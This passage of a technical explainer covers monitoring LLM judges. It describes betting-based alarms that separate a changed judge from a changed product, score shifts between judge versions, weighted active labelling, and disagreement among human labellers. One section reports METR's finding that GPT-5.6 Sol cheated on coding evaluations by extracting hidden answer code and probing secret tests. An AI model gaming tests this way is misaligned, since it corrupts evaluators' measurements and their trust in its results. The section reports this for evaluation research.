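5. For each scoring criterion, place one series of bets that g is now lower than its original average and another that it is higher. Raise an alarm when any bettor's money has grown by a factor of 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the accepted probability of ever raising a false alarm.

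If a judge that agreed with people on average starts to score everything 0.25 lower, the average g falls from 0.5 to 0.375. At the largest stake the method allows here, 2, each re-scored anchor then multiplies the bettor's money by about 1 + 2 × 0.125 = 1.25. With five criteria and an α of 10%, the alarm goes off once the money has grown 100-fold, which takes 21 re-scorings.

A stricter judge also lowers the scores in the main monitor, so both alarms may go off. Li's rule therefore waits for a guard window of W items after a main alarm before giving a verdict:

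- The verdict is "none" if neither monitor raises an alarm.
- It is "judge" if the anchor alarm comes alone, before the main alarm, or at most W items after it.
- It is "system" if the main alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within W items.

When both alarms go off within the window, the rule attributes them to a change in the judge, because the main monitor's evidence came from a judge that had changed. A real drop in quality at the same time goes undetected until the evaluator recalibrates the judge.

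The guarantee limits only the probability of blaming the judge when the product alone has changed, which is at most α. It does not limit the probability of blaming the product for a change in the judge, a mistake that happens whenever the main alarm goes off more than W items before the anchor alarm.

### A race between two alarms

Li tested the method on two public datasets of 1,498 items each. HelpSteer2 contains an assistant's responses, which people rated on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, which people rated on four. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strong judge and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the cheap one. Li collected all the scores in advance and replayed them in simulated streams, usually 60 per setting. Each stream had 1,200 items, as many as the shop's chatbot would produce in less than four days, with a change after item 300.

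The judge changed in one of three ways:

- Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the strong judge, which raised most average scores slightly, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The same strong judge received a stricter prompt, which lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and all of them by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.
- Li subtracted 0.25 from the scores and added noise.

Li imitated a worse product by filling one topic with items that the strong judge had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high.

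The table shows the verdicts for the artificial 0.25 reduction, with a guard window of 50 items. Each cell gives the number of "none", "system" and "judge" verdicts in 60 runs.

| Dataset and change | 200 anchors, one re-scored every 5 items | 50 anchors, one re-scored every 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, product only | 17 / 41 / 2 | 20 / 40 / 0 |
| HelpSteer2, judge only | 0 / 0 / 60 | 0 / 48 / 12 |
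| TL;DR, product only | 2 / 56 / 2 | 2 / 58 / 0 |
| TL;DR, judge only | 0 / 5 / 55 | 0 / 58 / 2 |

With the smaller anchor budget, the method wrongly attributed most changes in the judge to the product. The main monitor responded to the lower scores about 300 items before the anchor monitor did. A team that adds a few anchors to a sensitive monitor may therefore get a confident but wrong diagnosis, which is worse than an alarm with no stated cause.

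The smaller budget had fewer anchors, and the judge re-scored them less often. The difference in frequency seems to have mattered more. On HelpSteer2, the median anchor alarm came 120 items (24 re-scorings) after the change with the larger budget and 420 items (21 re-scorings) after it with the smaller one, so each re-scoring gave about equally strong evidence. A larger set still represents the stream better, but a team with only 50 anchors could gain a lot by re-scoring them more often.

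The same arithmetic helps explain the results for the real model change, which was much smaller:

| Anchors | Re-scorings after the change | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 112 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With 200 anchors on HelpSteer2, the median alarm took about 100 re-scorings. The smallest budget allowed fewer than half that many before the stream ended.

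The method never attributed this change of judge model to the product, but that error was very unlikely here because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall. The change was a deliberate move from a Pro model to a Flash model, which is closer to a change of model tier than to a routine update, although Li calls it a silent version bump.

The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it pushes the main monitor towards a false alarm about the product. Li ran it 60 times alone and 60 times together with a fall in product quality. On HelpSteer2, the method attributed the change only to the product in 29 of the 120 runs with a guard window of 50 items, 18 with a window of 150 and 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores more, it did so in 5, 1 and 0 runs. (Li's abstract reports the TL;DR result for the 300-item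 window as 240 correct out of 240, but the results table covers 120 runs.) The 110 HelpSteer2 runs counted as correct with the 300-item window include 53 in which the product had also got worse but the method attributed the change only to the judge.

A wider window delays every verdict that the system has changed. For the shop, 300 items is about a day, which seems a reasonable delay in exchange for fewer wrong verdicts. This setting cost roughly 65% to 70% as much as having the strong judge score the whole stream, not counting the human labels on the anchors. A setting that cost 21% as much missed most falls in product quality.

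Li also compared the anchor monitor with two older detectors on the same re-scored anchors. The first, a rolling z-test, compares the average gap in a recent window with the original average. Run at the 5% level after every re-scoring, it raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the betting method. Li describes the z-test as the industry default but cites no survey of company practice. The second detector, Page-Hinkley, adds up deviations from the average. With a threshold set on 60 extra unchanged streams, it raised false alarms on only 8% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 3% of unchanged TL;DR streams, but it detected the real model change in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs.

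### A fall in quality in one topic

The main monitor tests each combination of topic and criterion separately, because an average over all topics can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose refund answers make up a sixth of the shop's answers and their pass rate falls from 75% to 51%. The overall pass rate then falls by only four points. If the monitor tested only the overall rate and tolerated a five-point fall, this drop would be within its tolerance, however many answers the judge scored.

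In Li's test, the fall affected only the helpfulness of responses to creative requests. These are the shares of runs in which each version missed it:

| Items scored by the strong judge | All topics pooled | Separate topics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 98% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 27% |

Separate tests made detection possible, but only with enough strong-judge scores, because each test gets a fraction of the data and the monitor has to limit false alarms across all of them. With 30 combinations and an α of 10%, a bettor's money must grow by a factor of 300, compared with 50 for five pooled tests. Detection also varied widely between combinations. On HelpSteer2, the monitor almost never detected a fall in the ratings for complexity or verbosity, on which the cheap judge was least informative.

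The anchor monitor doesn't separate topics, because Li expects most changes in a judge to affect all topics. If a new version of the shop's judge became stricter only on refund answers, the anchor alarm would come late or not at all, and the main monitor might report that the chatbot's refund answers had got worse.

### When the judge has not changed but is wrong

The anchor monitor compares the judge with its own earlier behaviour, so it detects changes in that behaviour, not errors. It raises no alarm for a judge that was always too lenient, or for one that becomes less accurate because the outputs have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for the second case, where an unchanged judge comes to agree less with people, so a tool that claims to detect judge drift may be looking for that or for a change in the judge itself.

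The next table applies Li's rule to the shop, assuming there is enough data to trigger every alarm that should go off. The last row adds a case in which a new chatbot writes equally good answers in an unfamiliar style, and the judge passes only 70% of the good ones.

| What happens | Judge's pass rate, new answers | Judge's pass rate, anchors | True pass rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search breaks | 60% | 75% | 50% | System |
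| Supplier makes the judge stricter | 60% | 60% | 75% | Judge |
| New chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot | 78% | 75% | 70% | None |
| New chatbot's style puts the judge off | 60% | 75% | 75% | System |

The last two verdicts are misleading. In the third row, a real drop in quality raises no alarm, and in the fourth, the shop might withdraw a chatbot that is as good as the old one. A verdict of "system" therefore means only that no change in the judge was detected on the anchors.

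Only new human labels on current outputs can distinguish a changed judge from a changed system, because they give the right pass rate whatever caused the change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a setup that collects such labels on about 300 outputs a week, with extra weight on newer items.

Judges trained on stronger models' outputs still need these checks. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, such judges did relatively well on weaker models' responses but were less accurate on them than on the responses they had learned from.

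Li's gap statistic can also miss a change in the judge, because it tracks only an average. Suppose a new version of the shop's judge passes 80% of good answers and fails 40% of bad ones. It still passes 75% of the anchors, so the average gap is zero as before, but Youden's J has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2. The evaluator would detect this by also using the anchors' human labels to compare sensitivity and specificity.

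Li chose the "worse" items by the strong judge's scores, so the results show how well the monitor detects drops in product quality as scored by that judge, not drops that people would notice. The changes were also sudden and simulated, both judges came from one supplier, and Li, the sole author, ran the experiments on both datasets. The anchors' labels also go out of date if the human standard changes.

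### How much scores move between judge versions

Three studies from 2026 measured real version changes on identical texts. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had successive judges mark 977 Portuguese practice essays. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive judges review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* used research proposals and open-weight judges, whose exact weights the researchers could keep fixed.

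| Texts | Judge change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Up 45 points out of 1,000 |
| Essays | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Down 133 points |
| Essays | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Down 19 points |
| Essays | Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | Up 125 points |
| Essays | Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | Down 71 points |
| Papers | Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Share rated for acceptance falls from 62% to 10% |
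| Papers | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Same share falls from 68% to 15% |
| Proposals | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Up 0.33 standard deviations |
| Proposals | Gemma 3 to 4 | Down 0.11, within the margin of error |
| Proposals | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Up 0.45, with 93% of scores identical |

The direction of the shift varies even within one model family, so an evaluator can't assume that newer judges are stricter. Variation between runs is too small to explain the large shifts in the paper reviews. On a smaller sample of 22 to 24 papers, running the same version twice moved at most five papers across the acceptance threshold, while changing the version moved at least 15.

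The successive MiniMax judges that Yang and colleagues compared changed much less, with accuracy differing by at most 2.2 percentage points. But for most of the data in that comparison, the judge had to pick the better of two responses. A judge that marks everything down equally would still pick the same winner, so such a test can miss changes in strictness that shift a pass rate.

A shift in the average score may also matter less than other changes in a judge. Mistral Small 3.2 gave nearly every proposal the same score, though its written comments were still specific to each one. Gemma 4's average changed little, but it scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher, which probably made it a better judge.

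Guo removed the scores from reviews by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 and asked each version to rate the remaining text, to find out why the judge's ratings had changed. Replacing Opus 4.6's critique of a paper with Opus 5.5's lowered the share rated for acceptance by an average of 35 percentage points. Opus 5.5 had listed more faults, so its cut-off for acceptance wasn't the only thing that had changed. Guo also told both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted, but their acceptance rates still differed by 79 points on the smaller sample.

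The two versions agreed more on which papers were best than on raw ratings. When each selected its own top 30%, they made the same decision on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their raw ratings. Human reviewers in the smaller samples favoured acceptance about 30% of the time, a rate between those of the two versions, so one version was too strict and the other too lenient.

### Pinning a judge and replacing it

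The simplest defence against an unannounced change is pinning, which means requesting an exact, dated version of a model instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer one. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 OpenAI offered dated versions through its API, but Anthropic and Google did not. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* adds that a dated version on a supplier's servers doesn't guarantee fixed weights. An evaluator who needs fixed weights has to run an open-weight model and keep a copy.

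Suppliers also retire models. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. Guo counts five releases of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Pinning a judge is therefore a temporary solution, and the judge can still lose accuracy on newer outputs while it remains available.

A planned judge replacement is easier to check than a silent one, because the evaluator knows the date and can have both versions score the same outputs. Sunkavalli calculates that comparing the two versions on 20 essays would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift would need about 100 essays. This comparison doesn't require human labels, but the evaluator does need them to learn which version is closer to human scores or to put the new scores on the human scale. Calibrating each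 version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, though a single calibration would typically be off by about seven points.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes a trial of about 200 judge calls before a new version goes into use. The evaluator asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the scores fall on one value, or does the judge barely separate good anchors from flawed ones? If so, don't use it.
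2. Has the order of the outputs changed by more than it does when one version scores them twice? If so, score the old outputs again or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the general level of the scores moved? If so, recalibrate.

Measuring the shift on anchors alone can give the wrong size. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on other proposals. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the rest. In the trial, both versions should therefore also score a sample of recent outputs while the old one is still available. Once the supplier has withdrawn it, the evaluator can compare the new judge only with scores already on file.

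## Choosing which outputs people label next

People can label only a small share of current outputs, so the choice of outputs matters. Most of the earlier calculations assume random sampling, which uses many of the labels on answers that the judge already labels correctly. If a judge errs on 7.5% of answers, about 185 of 200 random labels will confirm its verdict. An evaluator might instead select certain types of output, outputs the judge is uncertain about, or outputs on which several judges disagree.

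### Why selected labels need weights

Suppose the shop buys a better judge. It has low confidence on 1,000 of the month's 10,000 answers and mislabels 30% of them. It has high confidence on the other 9,000 and mislabels 5%. Its overall error rate is 7.5% (300 + 450 = 750 errors), but if people label only the low-confidence answers, they will measure an error rate of 30%.

Adding some confident answers reduces this bias but does not remove it. If people label 50 uncertain answers and 150 confident ones, they will find about 15 errors in the first group and 7.5 in the second, which is 11% of the 200 labels. The evaluator can correct this figure because the evaluator knows each answer's chance of selection. Each labelled uncertain answer counts as 20 answers because it had a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, and each labelled confident answer counts as 60 because its chance was 1 in 60. The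 estimated number of errors is then 15 × 20 + 7.5 × 60 = 750, which is correct.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, apply such weights to prediction-powered inference. Let fᵢ be the judge's label for output i, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let Yᵢ be the human label. People label the output with probability πᵢ, and ξᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The estimated pass rate is the average over all n outputs of

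fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ / πᵢ

The first term is the judge's label, and the second corrects it. If a person labels the output, which happens with probability πᵢ, the correction is the judge's error divided by πᵢ. Otherwise it is zero, so on average the correction equals the error. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is. If every output has the same chance of being labeled, the method reduces to ordinary PPI.

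Suppose the new judge passes 82.5% of the 10,000 answers, and two thirds of its errors in each group are wrong passes. Among the 50 uncertain answers they label, people find about 10 wrong passes and 5 wrong fails. Each of these answers represents 20, so the judge passed about 5 × 20 = 100 too many uncertain answers. Among the 150 confident answers, people find about 5 wrong passes and 2.5 wrong fails. Each of these represents 60, so the judge passed about 2.5 × 60 = 150 too many confident answers. Subtracting all 250 from the judge's passes lowers the estimated pass rate to 80%.

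### How many labels each rule saves

The variance of the estimate is

[ Var(Y) + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1) ] / n

With pass/fail labels, (Y − f)² is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 when it is right. A group of N outputs with error rate e and m human labels therefore adds variance proportional to N²e/m. For a fixed total number of human labels, the variance is lowest when one more label would reduce it equally in every group, which happens when each output's chance of being labeled is proportional to the square root of its group's error rate.

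The table compares ways of dividing 200 labels for the new judge.

| Rule | Uncertain answers labelled | Confident answers labelled | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 180 | 3.8 points |
| Proportional to the error rate | 80 | 120 | 3.8 points |
| Half random, half proportional | 50 | 150 | 3.6 points |
| Proportional to its square root | 43 | 157 | 3.6 points |
| Mostly uncertain answers | 180 | 20 | 8.9 points |

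With the square-root rule, 175 labels would give the same precision as 200 chosen at random. Concentrating on the uncertain answers loses far more precision than the square-root rule gains, because the few labels on confident answers then carry very large weights. The resulting margin of error is wider than the 5.5 points that 200 human labels give without a judge.

The second row matters because a common uncertainty score, which Zrnic and Candès use for pass/fail labels, is proportional to the judge's estimated probability of being wrong. If those probabilities are accurate and the judge gives definite labels, sampling in proportion to them has exactly the same variance as random sampling, whatever the error rates. Mixing the two sampling rules achieves most of the possible reduction in variance.

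Sampling by output type saves little unless the judge's error rates differ a lot between types. In the refund example, the old judge erred on 20% of refund answers and 12.5% of others. The square-root rule would move only about 10 of the 200 labels to refunds and save about 1% of the budget. A fixed quota of refund answers is still useful if the shop wants a separate estimate for refunds.

Disagreement between judges can be a more precise sign of error. When two judges give different pass/fail labels, one of them must be wrong. Suppose two equally accurate judges disagree on 1,000 answers and are both wrong on 250 others. Each is still wrong on 7.5% of answers, as before, but the square-root rule now saves 35% of the labels. None of the experiments below tests this rule. Its weakness is that answers both judges get wrong, such as those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, have the lowest chance of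 getting a human label.

### What confident errors do to the variance

If an output has no chance of being labeled by a person, the correction can never include its error, and no weighting can fix the resulting bias. Giving the output a tiny chance avoids this bias but can make the estimate very unstable.

Suppose the judge is wrong about 100 answers but so confident that each has only a 0.1% chance of a human label. In about 90% of months, people label none of them, so the estimate misses all 100 errors and the calculated interval doesn't reflect them. In the remaining months, people usually label one, which counts as 1,000 answers and moves the estimated pass rate by 10 points.

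Zrnic and Candès limit this instability by mixing their rule with random sampling. If the shop picks half of the 200 answers it labels at random, every answer has at least a 1% chance of being labeled, so no single label can move the estimate by more than one point. They use past labels to choose the mixture if they have any, and otherwise split it evenly.

Drift makes this protection more important. Suppose the shop changes its chatbot and the judge now mislabels 20% of the answers it is confident about. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, because the evaluator still knows each answer's chance of selection. But the half-and-half rule from the table now gives an interval about 4% wider than random sampling would, because the rule was designed for the old pattern of errors.

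### Dividing seed labels between good and bad outputs

Lee and colleagues derived the formula behind the earlier split of 94 bad and 106 good seed answers for the shop's Rogan-Gladen correction in month two:

bad labels / good labels ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[ (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity) ]

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the stream. Bad outputs need more labels when the judge marks more of the stream as failing, or when it makes relatively more mistakes on bad outputs. The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. In the example, the pilot sample used to estimate the two error rates has ten good and ten bad outputs.

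For the shop's original judge in month one, the ratio of bad to good answers is 0.282 × √3 = 0.49, or about 66 bad and 134 good. The Rogan-Gladen margin is then 7.8 points, compared with 7.9 for a random sample and 8.5 for an equal split. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates and also got shorter intervals than with an equal split, but here a random sample does nearly as well as the rule. The rule helps more when bad answers are rarer in the seed set than in the stream, as they were after the search broke.

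Labeling more of the answers that the judge failed helps people find bad answers, but it biases the error rates unless the evaluator weights the labels. Suppose people label 100 answers that the original judge failed and 100 that it passed. They find about 64 bad answers in the first group and 8 in the second, so the judge seems to catch 89% of bad answers. But each label in the first group stands for 22 answers and each in the second for 78. The weighted counts of bad answers are about 1,400 and 600, so the judge's specificity, the share of bad answers it catches, is 70%.

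### Does choosing by uncertainty beat random sampling?

Zrnic and Candès compared their method on three datasets with random sampling that used the same predictions. Their method needed about 25% fewer labels to estimate Americans' approval of two politicians' messaging after the 2020 election, and 20% to 25% fewer in a study of protein structure. It needed over 60% fewer to estimate the relationship between age and income in census data, but errors in predicted income vary much more than errors in pass/fail labels. None of these tests used a language model as a judge.

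They also tested a version that starts with a predictive model trained on only ten survey responses and updates it as labels arrive. Without updates, choosing what to label by the model's uncertainty could be worse than random sampling. With updates, it needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than random sampling. But the random-sampling baseline kept the original model throughout, so the reduction could have come from better predictions rather than better choices of what to label.

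In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) separated the effect of updating the model from the effect of choosing responses by uncertainty. They reran the public code on the same survey and kept the updates, but chose responses at random at a constant rate. The intervals were slightly narrower than with the default half-and-half rule. They then compared a nearly constant rate with the uncertainty-driven rule on four datasets, including politeness ratings and wine reviews for which language models had predicted scores. The two rules gave intervals of similar width, and both did better than random sampling with a fixed model. Updating the model helped in these experiments, but choosing by uncertainty added no clear benefit.

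Their theorem is narrower than this experimental result because it covers only rules that set the chance of labeling an output without using that output, though they may use all earlier data. For such a rule, the part of the variance that depends on the chance p is the judge's average squared error divided by p. This term always falls as p rises, so the best choice is the highest rate allowed, and the learning procedure they study converges to it. The theorem also assumes that outputs come from a fixed distribution and caps p at the budget rate on every step. It therefore does not cover a team that saves labels in quiet months to use after a suspected fault.

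The theorem is consistent with Zrnic and Candès, whose square-root rule uses the current output and reduces the variance if the evaluator knows where the judge errs. The disagreement is about whether an evaluator can learn this well enough in practice. For the shop, even perfect knowledge would save only 25 labels in 200, and a poor estimate could easily waste more. Random sampling is the safer default for a pass rate. An evaluator with old labels can test another rule before using it by dividing each squared error by the chance the rule would have given that output of being labeled, then summing the results. The rule is promising if its total is clearly lower than the total for random sampling, provided that the old outputs resemble the new ones.

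### Several judges with different costs

An evaluator with a cheap judge and an expensive one must decide how much of the budget to spend on each. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes this choice separately for each output. For every available set of judges, the method estimates how uncertain the label would remain and adds the cost of the judges and the expected cost of a human label. It queries the set with the lowest total, then samples human labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty.

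They tested it on three healthcare tasks, using active inference with a single predictor as the baseline:

| Task | Predictors | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Checking AI-written summaries of laboratory results | Two language models with different costs | About 10% where the single-model methods tie |
| Estimating the rate of hypothyroidism | Two ordinary classifiers with equal costs | Up to 40% at the lowest budget, 20% at the highest |
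| Checking statements in hospital records | Two ordinary classifiers with equal costs | About 15% at the lowest budgets, none at high ones |

Only the first task used language-model judges. Its true labels came from errors the researchers had deliberately inserted into the records, so it didn't test agreement with clinicians. A 10% narrower interval is equivalent to having roughly a quarter more human labels. However, the baseline also used active sampling, so the results don't show how the method compares with random sampling. The budgets also leave out the fully labelled data that the method needs at the start. Brawand and colleagues warn that drift can make the method's uncertainty estimates out of date.

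### Preferences that a platform collects adaptively

On some platforms, users compare two models' answers, and the platform uses earlier votes to decide which pair to show next. The choice of pairs can change the ranking even if users' preferences stay the same. Suppose model A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. A Bradley-Terry ranking, which gives each model one score and predicts votes from the differences between scores, gives all three the same score if each pair has equal weight. If the platform mostly shows A against B, A ranks first, and collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't change that.

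Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, remove this effect by dividing each vote's contribution by the chance that the platform would show that pair. They also add a judge's predictions on prompts without votes, weighting the judge separately for each pair of models. In their synthetic experiments, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision, because a good judge let the platform show expensive pairs less often.

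The platform can reduce human voting on a pair only so far. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing the pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can keep the usual rate of improvement, in which quadrupling the total number of votes halves the error. An imperfect judge cannot restore that rate, because individual human preferences are noisy. Slower improvement may still be possible.

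Real leaderboards would benefit from more precision. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of the mathematics leaderboard on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

### Using the judge only where it helps

An evaluator can also keep the human sample random and use the judge's labels selectively. PPI++ gives the judge's labels the same weight on every output. If the judge's scores rise with human scores on one kind of output but fall as human scores rise on another, the two patterns can cancel out. In that case, PPI++ gives the judge's labels no weight.

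*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) uses the judge only on outputs where its scores are informative. The same filter is applied to the human-labelled and unlabelled outputs, so the estimate stays unbiased. In one constructed example, the judge's scores have no overall correlation with human scores, and PPI++ gains nothing. Using the judge on only half of the outputs reduces the estimate's variance by up to 16%, or by 8% if noise accounts for half of the variation in human scores.

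The evaluator has to learn the useful region from human labels, which is harder with a small seed set. In Xu and Sun's simulations of average scores, the filtered method still had lower error than PPI++ in every setting, with 50 to 500 labels. PPI++ sometimes did no better than human labels alone. A related method, stratified PPI, gives the judge a separate weight in each group of outputs. Brawand and colleagues say this substantially lowers variance when the judge's quality differs between groups. The shop could use stratified PPI to rely less on the judge for refund answers without changing which answers people label.

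## Studies of human labellers: disagreement and changing criteria

Choosing carefully which outputs people label makes each label more informative, but every method so far treats those labels as correct. The evaluator measures the judge against people, so when people change their standard, the judge appears to have made an error. Studies of labellers show that people revise their criteria as they work, and that some outputs have more than one defensible label.

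### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, ran a qualitative study with nine practitioners who used language models in real products. The participants used a tool called EvalGen to build automated graders for the same task, adapted from a real product's prompt. They could write their own criteria, ask EvalGen to suggest some, or start by grading a few outputs. For each criterion, EvalGen generates several candidate graders, some written as short Python programs and others as prompts for a language-model judge. The user grades a sample of outputs, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that agree best with those grades.

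The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their view of what the criteria should be. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them down beforehand. The study had nine participants and one task, so it shows that criteria drift happens, but not how many labels it changes or how soon the criteria settle.

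Suppose a labeller at the shop grades the 200 seed answers in date order. The 80th answer is polite and accurate, but it promises a phone call that nobody will make, and the labeller decides that such answers should fail. Some of the first 79 answers may contain the same promise and have already passed. The stricter rule then applies only to the later answers, so the chatbot seems to get worse during the month. Shuffling the answers before grading removes the false trend. To remove the inconsistency as well, the labeller can grade a pilot batch, write down the criteria and then regrade it.

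### When a new behaviour makes the rule decisive

Even when an evaluator has a written rule, the result for a new system may depend on that rule. METR (2026), which tests frontier AI models, reported such a case in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

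METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. The estimate then depended on how METR labelled these attempts:

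| Label for a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Each interval covers only the uncertainty under one rule, so the first excludes 71 hours and the second excludes 11.3 hours. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR could learn most about the model's limits, so it is not a neutral choice.

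METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Because METR published all three figures, readers can at least see how much the result depends on the rule. The labels also depend on whether METR detected the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

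### Answers with more than one defensible label

Labellers can disagree even with written criteria. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items that a reasonable person could label in more than one way. Most evaluators use forced choice, where each labeller must pick one option. They could instead ask for a response set, which is every option the labeller considers reasonable. If the options are pass and fail, the response set can be only pass, only fail, or both.

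An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes how response sets turn into forced choices:

forced choices = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of people who hold each response set for an item. E is a table of probabilities for careless mistakes, and F is a table of probabilities for which option people choose from their response set. If nobody makes careless mistakes, the formula for a pass/fail label is

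share choosing pass = θ(only pass) + f × θ(both)

where f is the probability that someone who accepts both labels picks pass. The evaluator observes only the left side. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without careless mistakes, forced choices cannot reveal θ unless the task has an option for every possible response set. Adding "maybe" to pass and fail would meet this condition, provided that labellers always choose it when both labels seem reasonable.

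Forcing people to choose one label hides whether they would accept both. In an example with two invented answers from the shop, people who accept both labels for answer A pick each one half the time.

| | Only pass is reasonable | Only fail is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose pass when forced | Would accept a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

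If the shop wants to review every answer that at least half of people would accept as a fail, it should review A but not B. The forced choices are identical for both answers, so the shop cannot use them to tell the two apart.

### How forced choices can select the wrong judge

Automated judges also have to give one label when either is reasonable, and it may not be the one people give. Suppose 70 of 100 answers have one right label, and either pass or fail is defensible for the other 30. People label the 70 clear answers correctly and, when forced to choose, pass the other 30. Judge A also labels the 70 correctly but fails the other 30, so it agrees with people on 70% of answers. Judge B mislabels 15 of the clear answers but passes all 30 unclear ones, so it agrees on 85%. An evaluator who picked the judge with higher agreement would choose B, although B mislabelled 15 answers and A mislabelled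 none.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected using forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In one example from the paper's code repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced-choice validation.

A case study in the earlier version shows why the choice of judge can reverse. Five judges rated the toxicity of online comments, which stood in for AI outputs. The original labellers had given only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each judge's decision to allow or remove a comment matched the decision implied by people's response sets.

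| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest agreement with the forced choices in every row, because the forced choices do not depend on the assumed share. If the true share was 30% or more, it was the wrong judge for the task. An evaluator who has only forced choices can run the same kind of analysis to see whether the preferred judge changes as the assumed share varies over a plausible range.

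An evaluator can also collect new labels to reconstruct the missing response sets in an old dataset. According to the code repository, about 100 outputs with both a forced choice and a response set are enough to do this reasonably well. More labellers per item also help. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, a decision based on one person's rating differed from the decision based on the whole population's ratings for 30% of items. For choosing a judge, one rating per item on a task that offered every option worked as well as three ratings per item on a task that didn't.

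The problem also affects pass rates corrected with PPI, which removes the judge's average error relative to the human labels. With forced choices, PPI therefore estimates how often people pick "pass" when they have to choose. Even if that estimate is precise, it can differ from the share of answers most people would find acceptable, which may be what the shop wants to know.

### Whether judges follow a changed definition

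When an organisation changes its rule on purpose, it can tell its labellers and edit the judge's prompt. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing the prompt works. The researchers asked 13 judges to decide whether users' requests were safe. One dataset contained 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Professional annotators had labelled these by category and severity, so the researchers could work out the right label for each under a new definition of "safe".
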